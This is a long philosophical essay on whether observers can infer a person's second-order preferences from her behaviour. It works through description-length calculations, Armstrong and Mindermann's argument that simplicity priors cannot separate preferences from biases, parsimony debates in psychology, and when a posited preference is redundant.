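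A rule picks one option from each row, which can be done in 1 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 ways. The numbers are the same if she starts from ∅, {h} or {p, h}. A complete rule covers all four starting points, so there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible rules, and specifying one takes 16 bits.

A person with a strict second-order preference always adopts the highest-ranked set she can reach. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank the four sets, but some rankings lead to the same rule. Suppose she ranks {p, h} first. These are the six ways to rank the rest:

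| Ranking below {p, h} | Choice between ∅ and {p} | Choice between ∅ and {h} | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅, {p}, {h} | ∅ | ∅ | A |
| ∅, {h}, {p} | ∅ | ∅ | A |
| {p}, ∅, {h} | {p} | ∅ | B |
| {h}, ∅, {p} | ∅ | {h} | C |
| {p}, {h}, ∅ | {p} | {h} | D |
| {h}, {p}, ∅ | {p} | {h} | D |

The order of {p} and {h} makes no difference by itself. They differ in both attributes, so she can choose between them only when she is aware of both, and then she can also choose {p, h}, which she prefers to either. The six rankings that put {p, h} first therefore produce four rules. The same is true whichever set she ranks first, so the 24 rankings produce 4 × 4 = 16 distinct rules, and specifying one takes only 4 bits.

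An observer who gave each of the 24 rankings the same prior would count some rules twice. Gilboa and Samuelson describe this as a general problem for Bayesians, who must recognise when two descriptions express the same theory.

A complete rule takes 12 fewer bits to describe under a second-order preference than under arbitrary rules. If the observer treats all the rules under each hypothesis as equally probable, a complete record that fits a second-order preference is 2¹² = 4,096 times as probable under that hypothesis as under arbitrary rules. If the prior odds are 30 to 1 against the second-order preference, a penalty of 4.9 bits, the posterior odds are about 137 to 1 in its favour.

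However, the observer gets the full saving only if he sees what the person does in every situation. Suppose he sees only one change, in which a woman with no relevant attributes becomes aware of both p and h and adopts {p, h}. This had a probability of 1 in 4 under arbitrary rules. The probability was the same under a second-order preference, because any of the four sets might have been her favourite, so there is no saving.

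If she then keeps {p, h} whenever she reconsiders pleasure, health or both, the second-order preference saves 1, 1 and 2 bits respectively, because it implies that she will keep them. These 4 bits bring the posterior odds to 16/30, still slightly against the second-order preference. Watching her for longer won't help, because an arbitrary rule also has her do the same thing each time the same situation recurs. To learn more, the observer would have to see what she does from other starting points, but someone who already has the preferences she most wants never moves to those starting points.

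A change that happens in more steps can give the observer more evidence. Suppose she first becomes aware only of pleasure and adopts {p}, then reconsiders pleasure and keeps it. Later she becomes aware of both attributes and adopts {p, h}, which she keeps whenever she reconsiders either or both. Positing the second-order preference now saves 5 bits, slightly more than the 4.9 bits needed to specify it. All this assumes that the observer knows what she is aware of at each point, which Ruth's neighbour doesn't.

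The possible saving grows quickly with more attributes. With three, specifying an arbitrary rule takes 96 bits, but specifying a ranking of the eight sets takes at most 15.3. The observer also has more situations to observe, but needs to see only a small fraction of them to save 5 bits.

However, other short rules can shorten the description of a person's changes as much or more. One such rule is that whatever a person becomes aware of starts to matter to her. It produces the same changes as rule D without ranking preferences. Under this rule, the history of the woman who moves straight to {p, h} and stays there has a probability of 1, compared with only 1/4 under the hypothesis that she has some second-order preference. A second-order preference justifies its added complexity when a person's changes are too orderly for arbitrary rules but too selective for a rule like this one. For example,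 she might take up some considerations and drop others, while always treating the same alternatives in the same way.

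## What simplicity cannot settle

The neighbour compared only a few explanations of Ruth's year, and in all of them he assumed that she was an ordinary person who usually acts on her preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that a simplicity prior can't replace that assumption, even though contrived explanations tend to be long. They were studying how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but their argument also applies to human observers.

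### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. Her reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. Her planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her reasoning, mistakes and biases. Her policy π specifies what she does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if

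p(R) = π

With a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. If Ruth refuses every cigarette, she may dislike smoking and be good at getting what she wants, or she may love smoking and be very bad at getting what she wants. Watching her for longer won't show which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer already knows her whole policy, π.

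Three of the least plausible pairs are also among the simplest:

| Pair | What Ruth wants | How she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | She follows π whatever the rewards are |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what π specifies: a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | To avoid what π specifies: a reward of −1 for that action and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the lowest reward |

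Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shortest program for Ruth's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. A program can produce her behaviour from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 10 bits, every compatible pair takes at least 990 bits. A program can also construct each of the three pairs in the table from her behaviour, with an instruction such as "reward whatever she does". If this takes 20 bits, each of those pairs takes at most 1,020 bits. No compatible pair can therefore be more than 30 bits shorter than any of the three.

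A sensible pair of planner and reward also has an opposite that produces the same behaviour. Suppose Ruth wants to be healthy and pursues this imperfectly. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have her planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, her behaviour stays the same, but she now wants to be ill and imperfectly works against that desire. The two descriptions differ only slightly in length.

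However, pairs close to the minimum length can still differ greatly in probability. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a pair that is 30 bits shorter is about a billion times as probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest, inference with a simplicity prior might well identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the pairs in the table, and they offer this claim only as a conjecture.

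Their main reason is that people's judgments about rationality are complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how strong such biases are. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds about their own. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to separate people's preferences from their mistakes.

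These are reasons to expect a long description, but any description of Ruth's behaviour must already include the effects of her biases. A sensible pair adds a judgment about which influences on her behaviour are biases. The conjecture fails if a short rule can derive that judgment from the behaviour. Disagreement is weak evidence that no such rule exists, since people also disagree about questions with short answers.

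### Six chocolate buyers

Armstrong (2021) argues more directly, in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour. An observer therefore has to get the extra information from somewhere else.

In his example, a man bids for chocolate in an auction where he has a reason to bid what it is worth to him. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions a high or low number, then announces either "sweet" milk chocolate or "sour" dark chocolate. Suppose the man bids £8 for milk and £4 for dark, plus £1 after a high number and minus £1 after a low one. (The amounts are invented.) At least six combinations of preferences and biases explain these bids:

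| Chocolate he prefers | Why the number affects his bid | Why the words affect his bid |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | They don't |
| Milk | He enjoys naming a price near it | They don't |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | He enjoys naming a price near it | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | He enjoys chocolate more if it is called sweet |
| Dark | He enjoys naming a price near it | He enjoys chocolate more if it is called sweet |

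In the last four rows, dark chocolate is worth £8 to him and milk £4 before he hears the description. The word "sweet" then adds £4 and "sour" subtracts £4. If all six explanations are equally probable, choosing one takes about 2.6 bits of information that his bids don't contain.

The auctioneer could call the dark chocolate "full-bodied" and see whether the bids rise. Armstrong replies that such experiments help only because we already assume a lot about people, for example that certain words have unpleasant connotations and that people want money for what it buys. Without those assumptions, an observer can explain each new result by supposing that the man enjoys one more thing.

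The argument shows that behaviour alone doesn't logically determine preferences. The missing information could still be small, and the sensible explanation could sometimes be the shortest. A few ordinary assumptions would be enough to infer the chocolate buyer's preferences.

An observer who only wants to predict the bids can ignore the difference. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* similarly notes that the relative probability of two physical theories with identical predictions doesn't matter in practice. But someone buying the man a present needs to know which chocolate he likes.

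### Three readings of a changing life

Neither Armstrong nor Mindermann applies the argument to second-order preferences, but it extends to them. Let H_t be the first-order preferences on which Ruth acts in month t, so that her history is H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on. At least three strange readings fit any such history:

| Reading | What Ruth wants in month t | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A dated plan | To do in each month exactly what she does in that month, under one fixed first-order preference | She does it |
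| Welcoming whatever comes | To have the preferences H_t+1 | She acquires them |
| Resisting every change | To keep the preferences H_t | Her self-control is too weak, and she moves to H_t+1 |

On the dated plan, Ruth never changed her mind, because she always preferred to smoke last year and abstain this year, as someone might plan to give up cigarettes at thirty. If she welcomes every change, then each one, including any relapse, results from a successful second-order preference. If she resists every change, she wanted to remain a smoker and has become a runner against her will.

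Each reading consists of Ruth's history plus one short rule. The rule is the same length whether the history covers one year or fifty, and finding a shorter way to describe that history doesn't help to separate the readings. If "Ruth's habits are getting healthier" shortens the description, it does so for all three readings, and each still adds only its rule about what she wants. Each reading can also give her behaviour the same probabilities as the best ordinary explanation does. The neighbour's Bayesian calculation can then separate the readings only by their prior probabilities.

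For their formal test, Boissonnet and colleagues assume that people have a fixed second-order preference and can put it into effect. This excludes the last two readings, because someone who welcomes whatever comes has no fixed second-order preference, and someone who resists every change can't put hers into effect. The assumptions are reasonable for many people, but they don't come from the choices themselves.

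Offering Ruth a pill that would freeze her present preferences does not settle the matter by itself. If she resists every change, she should take it, but if she refuses, the observer can say that her self-control was too weak for that as well. Her refusal counts as evidence only if he assumes that she controls a single decision about a pill better than she controls her habits. That is a sensible assumption, since taking a pill once is easier than resisting a craving every day.

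### Assumptions about how people reason

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Researchers can build similar assumptions into their models, and much recent work does so.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together from choices in a repeated game. Its model allows for random lapses, a tendency to repeat actions, and planning only one step ahead. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes people do the best they can with limited memory and tries to infer how much they remember. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who is still learning how to get what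 she wants. They guarantee that a method will recover information about her preferences under some assumptions about how she learns, and prove that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even under the strong assumption that people maximise their expected rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that make this assumption.

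Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show how an observer might do better by intervening. In their model, a person tries several options and learns from experience which ones tend to go well. A biased person sometimes misperceives the outcome. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, she perceives a success with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Here u is the probability that Ruth perceives a success as a success, and v is the probability that she perceives a failure as a success. Suppose she enjoys 40 per cent of her runs and 60 per cent of her swims, but remembers half of the bad sessions as good (u = 1, v = 0.5). She then believes she enjoys 70 per cent of her runs and 80 per cent of her swims. An unbiased person who really does enjoy them that much, and who starts with the same beliefs, would choose each activity exactly as often as Ruth does,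 so their choices alone cannot tell us which of them is biased.

Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect a different kind of bias, in which people dismiss bad outcomes more readily the more confident they already are. The observer makes an activity go badly many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually gives it up, while a sufficiently confident biased person carries on. The proof assumes that the observer is comparing two types of person and already knows how each learns, so intervening reduces the need for assumptions but doesn't remove it. The researchers also leave open whether the observer could identify this bias without intervening.

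It might be useful to assume that second-order preferences usually last longer than the first-order preferences they concern, and that people have some influence over their habits. The first assumption makes it unlikely that Ruth welcomes every change in her preferences, and the second makes it unlikely that she resists every change and always fails. Both have exceptions. For example, a woman with dementia may dislike every change in her preferences and be unable to prevent any of them.

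### Reports, regret and physiology

The neighbour could also ask Ruth. If she says she had wanted for years to enjoy exercise, few people would seriously consider that she was resisting every change. But speech is behaviour, and a complete policy already includes everything she would say. A reading on which she wants the opposite of what she reports is only slightly longer than the ordinary one.

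To use her answer, the neighbour has to assume that people's statements about their own preferences are usually true. He can partly check this by comparing what people say they will do with what they later do, but this only tests their predictions. A woman could correctly predict that she will go running and still be wrong, or lying, about whether she wanted to become a runner.

Regret raises the same difficulty. Ruth might wince when she remembers her old habits, and her pulse might rise when she passes the off-licence. To interpret these signs, the neighbour needs to know that a wince usually accompanies regret and that a racing pulse can mean fear or excitement. People learn these connections partly from their own experience and partly from what others report. Interpreting the signs therefore requires some of the same assumptions as interpreting the reports, although the signs are harder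 to fake.

This is a reason to state the assumptions, but the evidence is still useful. An observer who assumes that people sometimes know what they want can learn a lot from Ruth's old diary. Without some assumption of that kind, the observer can't infer even first-order preferences.

### Applying simplicity to the mechanism

A more promising reply is to look for the simplest account of the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this works. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand. Bob's confidence suggests that he has that pair. Alice calls, paying to see his cards. She may want money and be judging by the probabilities, and so expect to win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence.

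Alice's reasoning might distinguish these motives, even though her decision doesn't. One procedure is to estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half. The other is to estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. Someone who could see which procedure Alice was following would have good evidence of what she wanted.

Similarly, suppose Ruth's brain represented the sort of person she wanted to be, compared this with her present preferences, and made her try harder when they differed. This would be strong evidence of a second-order preference. If she instead welcomed whatever preferences came, the process would have to represent next month's preferences before she had them. A short rule added to her history can describe that pattern, but not a process that could plausibly occur in her brain.

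This reply has two limits. First, an observer has to know what the parts of the process represent, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is hard even for a computer program with helpful variable names. Second, the process may not divide neatly into wants and ways of pursuing them. Preferring faster programs cannot replace evidence about the process, because the indifferent pair produces Ruth's behaviour about as quickly as any program that generates it directly.

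### Treating preference as a stance

Armstrong (2019) goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that a person's preferences are interpretations that others adopt for some purpose, not facts about the person. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict it. Armstrong's preference stance allows the agent to be irrational, and its purpose is to find out what would satisfy her. Evolution has given people an instinctive way of interpreting each other, which he calls an "empathy machine" and which makes one interpretation feel like an observation.

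This may explain why the dated plan seems absurd even though it fits. But there may still be a fact about a preference even if behaviour doesn't determine it. Alice either is or isn't trying to lose, whether or not anyone can tell from her call. On the mental reading of preference, Ruth's wish is a state of mind, and it likewise either existed before the changes or didn't. The stance is more persuasive where even complete knowledge of her mind wouldn't settle the matter, for example if she had only a vague dissatisfaction that several descriptions would fit equally well.

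### A language with a word for health

All these comparisons of length depend on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

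Less artificial languages can also differ on which description is shorter. Suppose one language has a single term for "wants to be healthy". In that language, as in the neighbour's earlier calculation, a second-order preference gives the shorter description of Ruth's year, at 11.7 bits compared with 13.6 for separate changes.

Suppose a second language has no term for health. The neighbour has to list a healthy person's habits: not smoking, rarely drinking, going to bed early, exercising, eating well and spending few evenings in front of a screen. If specifying the healthy alternative takes 1 bit for each habit, this definition lengthens the description with the second-order preference by 6 bits, to 17.7. The description with separate changes still takes 13.6 bits, because it needs only the names of the habits that changed. The odds are now about 17 to 1 in favour of separate changes, although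 Ruth's behaviour is the same.

Defenders of description length reply that changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, because one can always add a dictionary that translates between the two languages. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) points out that this doesn't preserve the order of the lengths. In a language with both addition and multiplication, a program that adds and a program that multiplies may be equally long. In a language with only addition, the program that multiplies is longer because it first has to define multiplication.

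More data can reduce the problem. If the neighbour described a hundred people, he would need to define health only once, which would add 0.06 bits per person. A term that shortens many descriptions is worth having, which may be why ordinary languages have a word for health. But data can outweigh the added length of a definition only when the hypotheses predict different things. The dated plan and the other strange readings make the same predictions as the ordinary explanation, so the choice of language still affects their relative probabilities however long he watches.

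### Parsimony in psychology

Psychologists have argued about simplicity for more than a century, mostly in research on animals. In the 1890s, C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's canon, as this rule is known, would count against attributing a second-order preference to Ruth whenever habit or a new concern for health could explain what she did. Hirschman's case against parsimony in economics, by contrast, favoured allowing for second-order preferences.

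Voudouris's *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* lists nine ways in which psychologists have defined a simple mental process, several of which conflict. After two sightings of puffins apparently scratching themselves with sticks, some researchers suggested that the birds had been playing and scratched themselves by accident. This explanation is simpler if a simple process is one that is common among animals, since tool use is rare. But tool use may be the simpler explanation if a simple process is one that relies on abilities the species already has, because puffins build nests and so may already understand how to use materials.

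The definitions also lead to different conclusions about Ruth. If a simpler process is one with simpler representations, a new concern for health is simpler than a second-order preference, because it doesn't require her to think about her own preferences. But if a simpler process is one that needs less experience, a second-order preference may be simpler than habit, since one wish could affect several activities at once while each habit takes time to learn.

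Even an agreed definition of simplicity wouldn't show that simple explanations are more likely to be true. Voudouris reports Starzak's objection to a common argument that they are. The argument relies on the fact that an animal is at least as likely to have ability A as to have both A and B. Starzak objects that the competing hypotheses are that it has both and that it has A without B, and either may be more probable.

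This affects the neighbour's earlier assumption that a new concern for health was three times as probable as a second-order preference. He assumed this partly because the second hypothesis included both the concern and an earlier wish for it. But he should compare a concern that followed such a wish with one that didn't, and mentioning the wish doesn't make the former less probable than the latter. He needs to know how often people who start caring about their health had previously wanted to care about it.

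Endress gives a reason to distrust the appeal of simple explanations. In one experiment, participants read about an alien with two symptoms and overwhelmingly preferred to explain them with one disease rather than two. He suggests that a single cause may be easier to hold in memory. In related experiments, participants misremembered how often things had occurred, in ways that supported their preferred explanation. The neighbour might similarly forget the habits that Ruth didn't change.

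In another of those experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, even when the total number of causes was higher. If the four changes are separate, they have four unexplained causes. If a new concern for health explains them all, only that concern is unexplained. If a wish produced the concern, there are two causes, but only the wish is unexplained. The explanations with and without the wish are therefore equally simple by this standard, but the one without it is simpler if every cause counts.

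Endress also argues that the human mind evolved through many useful shortcuts, so a true explanation of what people do may be formally complicated. His title refers to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to describe the planets' motion. Epicycles made it easier to calculate planets' positions with the tools then available, though people often mock them as clumsy.

There are still good reasons to start with simple hypotheses. They are usually easier to refute. Endress also cites work by Kelly showing that someone who starts with them and adds complexity only when necessary changes her mind less often on the way to the truth. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, but it quotes Sterkenburg's (2025) argument that preferring simplicity is a good means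 of learning even if the truth turns out to be complicated.

Simplicity can also help researchers think of alternatives. Voudouris cites a survey of 220 comparative psychologists in which about half found Morgan's canon, or the related distinction between associative and cognitive processes, useful for designing control experiments. He concludes that psychologists should use simplicity to generate hypotheses but not to choose between them. This seems too strict where the data count against the more flexible hypothesis, as in MacKay's number sequence, but it is better advice where two hypotheses predict the same behaviour.

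Ruth's neighbour can use simplicity to decide what to check first. He could start by supposing that she has only a new concern for her health, because that hypothesis is easier to refute. A single old diary entry could count strongly against it.

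## When the posited preference is redundant

If no diary turns up, Ruth's neighbour may wonder whether he loses anything by leaving a second-order preference out of his account of her year. A posited preference is redundant if removing it leaves every prediction the same and makes the explanation no longer. More exactly, a second-order preference Q in a hypothesis H is redundant if some other hypothesis H′ leaves Q out, is no longer than H, and satisfies

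P(E | H′) = P(E | H)

for every observation E that one wants to predict.

Redundancy therefore depends on the range of observations. Q might be redundant for the neighbour, who sees Ruth leave the house in running shoes, but not for a doctor who knows which treatments she asks for. The condition on length matters too. If the neighbour needs four separate causes to make the same predictions without the wish, the wish is still useful as a summary.

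A redundant preference may still exist. A woman may love running, and approve of loving it, for forty years without her approval ever affecting anything an observer could see, as in Hirschman's case of permanent agreement. The observer has no reason to mention her approval, but he hasn't shown that she lacks it.

A second-order preference can be redundant in three ways. A wider first-order ranking may explain the same behaviour, the person's present preferences may predict her next choice just as well without it, or a simple rule may produce the same changes.

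### Absorption into a wider ranking

Ruth's wish to be someone who likes running might just be a preference about how her life goes. Suppose that, before she changed, she ranked outcomes that specify both what she does and what she likes. The values are invented.

| Outcome | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|
| She runs, and prefers running to television | 9 |
| She watches television, and prefers it to running | 6 |
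| She runs, but would rather watch television | 3 |

Her tastes are fixed for tonight, so she watches television. But she would give up to 3 units for a course that made her prefer running. A single ranking explains both choices, much as in Jeffrey's treatment of the reluctant smoker.

Anyone can rewrite a ranking of preferences in this way, by including the preferences in the description of the outcomes, so we learn nothing about Ruth in particular from the fact that it can be done. We learn more by asking why the first outcome is worth more to her than the others. If the only reason is that her runs would be pleasant and keep her healthy, the neighbour can say that Ruth wants pleasant, healthy evenings and believes that liking running would provide them. This already implies that she would take the course, so a further preference for being someone who likes running is redundant.

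To test whether the posited preference is redundant, an observer could offer Ruth the same pleasure and health without the change in preference. Suppose she has promised to run with a friend three times a week and will keep her promise whatever happens. For £40 she can buy audiobooks that make the runs pleasant, although she would still rather watch television. For £60 she can take a course that makes the runs equally pleasant and also makes her prefer them to television. If she pays the extra £20, she seems to value the preference itself, unless the course has another advantage the observer has overlooked. If she buys the audiobooks, she may not value the preference, or may value it at less than £20.

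Another argument for putting every second-order preference into the wider ranking is philosophical. It concerns instrumental rationality, the choice of suitable means to one's ends. It is directed against the views that a second-order preference overrides the first-order preferences it conflicts with and that it strengthens the ones it favours.

A thrifty woman might prefer saving £100 to spending it, but find thrift dull and wish she preferred spending. If her wish overrode her preference, she ought to spend the money tonight, but that would give her an evening she didn't want and leave her as thrifty as before. Her wish gives her a reason to do things that might change her, such as going on holiday with extravagant friends. On this argument, second-order preferences bear only on actions that change or maintain first-order preferences.

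The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel gave an example that counts against the idea that second-order desires have extra force. A man wants a Porsche and wishes he didn't. He might reasonably conclude that he ought to get rid of the wish, because it is spoiling his fun. Drawing on the work of Gary Watson and others, Ferreira (2017) similarly concludes in *Conflicted Individuals* that if a second-order desire has special authority, something other than its being second-order must explain why.

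On this argument, a second-order preference does not need a separate rank, but we still have to posit the preference. Without the thrifty woman's wish in the wider ranking, we would no longer expect her to go on the holiday. We also can't replace the wish with an ordinary preference for spending over saving, because that would contradict her existing preference for saving. So the ranking has to include outcomes in which she prefers different things.

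If the argument is right, the neighbour should look for actions that would alter or protect what Ruth likes. Some of these actions are ordinary. For example, if she puts up with a miserable first month of running when swimming would give her the same exercise more pleasantly, she may be trying to acquire a taste for running.

### Screening off by present preferences

Suppose Ruth's wish did make her like running, and the liking is now settled. To predict whether she will run on Tuesday, the neighbour needs to know how much she likes running, what else she could do and whether she expects rain. He doesn't need to know how she came to like it. If F is the whole of her present first-order preferences and B is her beliefs and options, then

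P(next choice | F, B, Q) = P(next choice | F, B)

Statisticians would say that F and B "screen off" Q from her next choice. One could test this by comparing people who had wished to like running with people who hadn't, where both groups like running equally and have the same options. If both groups are equally likely to run on Tuesday, the equality holds.

Such a test depends on measuring F accurately. If researchers mismeasure how much people like running, the wish may help to predict their choices because it makes up for the error. Asking people what they would choose can introduce the opposite problem. Ferreira warns that they may report what they would like themselves to choose, so that the measure of first-order preferences already includes some second-order ones.

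Even when the equality holds exactly for the next choice, it can fail for later ones. Suppose Ruth has a 2 per cent chance each week of losing her liking for running, perhaps through an injury or a bad winter. If she has the second-order preference, she then works at recovering the liking and has a 30 per cent chance of doing so each week. Without the second-order preference, her weekly chance of recovering it is 5 per cent.

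| Probability that she likes running | With the second-order preference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| After one week | 98 per cent | 98 per cent |
| After two weeks | 96.6 per cent | 96.1 per cent |
| After a year | 94 per cent | 72 per cent |

With these invented numbers, the neighbour can ignore the second-order preference when predicting next week, but not when predicting next year. The difference comes entirely from what Ruth does after something disrupts her liking for running. If nothing ever did, the second-order preference would stay redundant however long he watched.

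Suppose Ruth smokes at a party after a year without cigarettes, then throws the rest of the packet away the next morning. *The Addict in Us all* argues that addicts and non-addicts alike have desires that persist even when they believe the objects of those desires are worthless or harmful. If so, Ruth may still have had some desire for cigarettes after her year without them. That desire may be enough to explain why she smoked, but not why she threw the rest of the packet away.

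As with failed attempts to quit, the motive that opposes the craving need not be a second-order preference. *Addiction and autonomy* describes theories on which addicts fail to act on what they "truly want" when they have a chance to take the drug. Different philosophers have identified what the addict truly wants with a second-order volition, a judgment about what is best, or long-standing values. Any of these could lead Ruth to throw the packet away. The neighbour can infer from the relapse that something besides her craving affects what she does, but still has to find out what it is.

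Suppose someone offers Ruth £500 to take a safe drug that would make her prefer television to running again. She might refuse without having a second-order preference, because if she now wants to be running next year, she has a first-order reason to refuse a drug that would stop her. Her refusal is better evidence of a second-order preference if the drug wouldn't change what she does. For example, she might be about to spend a year at a research station with no television and compulsory daily exercise. If she still refuses, and the £500 would more than make up for a year of disliking the exercise, she probably cares about the preference itself.

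### Replacement by a rule

In the earlier count of rules for two attributes, someone who simply adopts everything she notices changed in the same way as someone with a certain second-order preference. In the notation of Boissonnet and colleagues' model, where M holds her relevant attributes and A those she becomes aware of, her rule is

M_t+1 = M_t ∪ A

Suppose another person ranks every set of attributes above all the smaller sets inside it, because she thinks it is better to consider more attributes. Every set she can reach lies inside M_t ∪ A, so she always chooses M_t ∪ A. The two people have identical histories, no matter how many attributes there are or how long an observer watches.

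With three attributes, there are 40,320 ways to rank the eight possible sets, and 48 of them always lead to the same changes as the rule "adopt everything". An observer who has seen only those changes gains nothing by positing one of the 48 rankings, because the rule is shorter and predicts the same history.

If Ruth hears that her running route is unfashionable and gives that no weight, she isn't adopting everything she notices. But her indifference also rules out the 48 rankings, because anyone with one of them would have started to care about fashion. To tell the rule from the rankings, the neighbour needs evidence from outside the model, in which awareness simply happens to people.

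For example, he could see whether Ruth looks for considerations she has been missing. Suppose she currently cares only about pleasure, and she can pay for a talk on what else people consider when they plan their evenings. The talk won't make her evenings more pleasant, but she has a reason to pay for it if she wants to take more into account, and none if she merely adopts whatever she notices. She might also pay out of curiosity. He could also try to convince her that people with many considerations in mind choose badly. If she has a second-order preference, she might revise it and become more selective, whereas an automatic habit of adopting whatever she notices would probably persist.

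### Several preferences that look like one

Ferreira's results show how easily a single ranking can conceal several preferences. He proves that any ranking of at least three options is the result of a majority vote among some collection of different preferences, each of which sorts the options into at most two classes, better and worse.

Suppose Ruth would choose a run over a swim and a swim over a glass of wine. She may have that ranking and nothing more. Or she may have one motive that favours vigorous exercise, and so puts the run above the other two, and another that favours avoiding alcohol, and so puts the run and the swim above the wine:

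| Choice | Vigorous exercise | Avoiding alcohol | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run or swim | Run | Tie | Run |
| Swim or wine | Tie | Swim | Swim |
| Run or wine | Run | Run | Run |

The vote gives exactly her original ranking. Ferreira proves a similar result for Borda's rule, under which each ranking gives an option one point for every option below it. In both cases, the combined preferences can produce a set of choices if and only if a single ranking explains all of those choices, a condition called WARP. So we can't tell from choices that satisfy WARP whether someone has one preference or several. Choices that violate WARP rule out both a single ranking and these two ways of combining several.

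These theorems concern several first-order preferences, with no second-order preference ranking them. But they imply that if a person's second-order preference settles her inner conflicts so consistently that her choices satisfy WARP, an observer can predict all those choices from one first-order ranking. The second-order preference is then redundant for predicting what she picks from any menu at that time. The theorems don't cover how her ranking might change later.

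Inconsistent choices can reveal more than consistent ones. In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) asks whether inconsistent choices come from one preference pursued with errors or from several pursued deliberately. Liang looks for an explanation with few preferences and few unexplained choices. Suppose one preference leaves 30 of Ruth's 100 choices unexplained, two leave 4, and three leave 3. Two preferences seem to be the best explanation. Liang shows that, under certain conditions, this approach recovers the true number of preferences exactly. However, that number doesn't show whether Ruth would rather be without one of her preferences.

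Ferreira argues that two models with the same predictions create a problem only if both are plausible in the circumstances and it matters which is right, as it does when someone is choosing a present for the chocolate buyer. Ferreira discusses a case from Manzini and Mariotti in which a person chooses by going down a checklist, discarding every option that lacks the next property. Her choices look exactly as if she had a single ranking. Suppose health is at the top of Ruth's list, and she chooses a run alone in the rain over a pleasant, cheap evening with friends. She may care only about health, or she may have stopped at the first item because she was too tired to think about the others.

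Manzini and Mariotti suggest separating such explanations with evidence other than choices, such as surveys, and adopting the more parsimonious model if that evidence doesn't settle the matter. Ferreira objects that parsimony seems to have little to do with identifying the process behind a choice, and may even lead us to reject the right one. By the same reasoning, redundancy is a good reason to leave a second-order preference out of a predictive model, but not much reason to conclude that Ruth doesn't have one.

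### A loose pattern in behaviour and speech

So far, the second-order preference has been something that Ruth either has or lacks. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, doubts that preferences are so definite. In his view they are patterns that people use to predict and talk about one another, and second-order preferences are a subset of them. He gives three things that "a smoker wants to quit" might mean:

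- She would take a pill that stopped her from smoking.
- She has certain emotions and ways of talking about quitting.
- If she were training a very powerful AI system, she would try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences.

Steiner thinks these share a pattern but not an essence. If he is right, there may be no answer to whether a smoker who constantly talks about quitting but would refuse the pill really has the second-order preference.

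Even a loose pattern can be useful for prediction. If smokers who talk about quitting are much more likely than others to accept the pill, the neighbour can use one term for both tendencies instead of describing each separately. If knowing that someone talks about quitting didn't help him predict whether they would take the pill, the term would be redundant, and he should just say which of these things the smoker does. Whether the pattern is worth naming therefore depends partly on how often its parts occur together, which is an empirical question.

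The parts might also occur together because of a common cause, even if it takes different forms in different people. Glass and dry pasta are both fragile, although their structures have little in common. Similarly, one smoker might have a clear picture of the person she wants to be, and another might feel a vague disgust whenever she notices her craving. Both could be forms of a disposition to oppose one's own preference. On this view, Steiner may be right that there is no shared essence, but the disposition would still explain what each smoker does.

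### What a person truly wants

A second-order preference that doesn't help predict a person's behaviour might still matter for deciding which of their desires to respect. In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, Ferreira argues that knowing whether people identify with their preferences could refine judgments about their welfare. Two women might make the same choices for the rest of their lives, one content with her preferences and the other wishing she had different ones. Someone who could help them would have a reason to treat them differently.

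Many philosophers have thought that a second-order preference, or something close to it, shows which desire is really the person's own. David Lewis, for example, held that people value something only if they desire to desire it. Frankfurt later required more. According to Ferreira, one of his proposals was that the person has made up her mind without reservation, and the other was that she is satisfied with her higher-order desire and has no interest in changing it.

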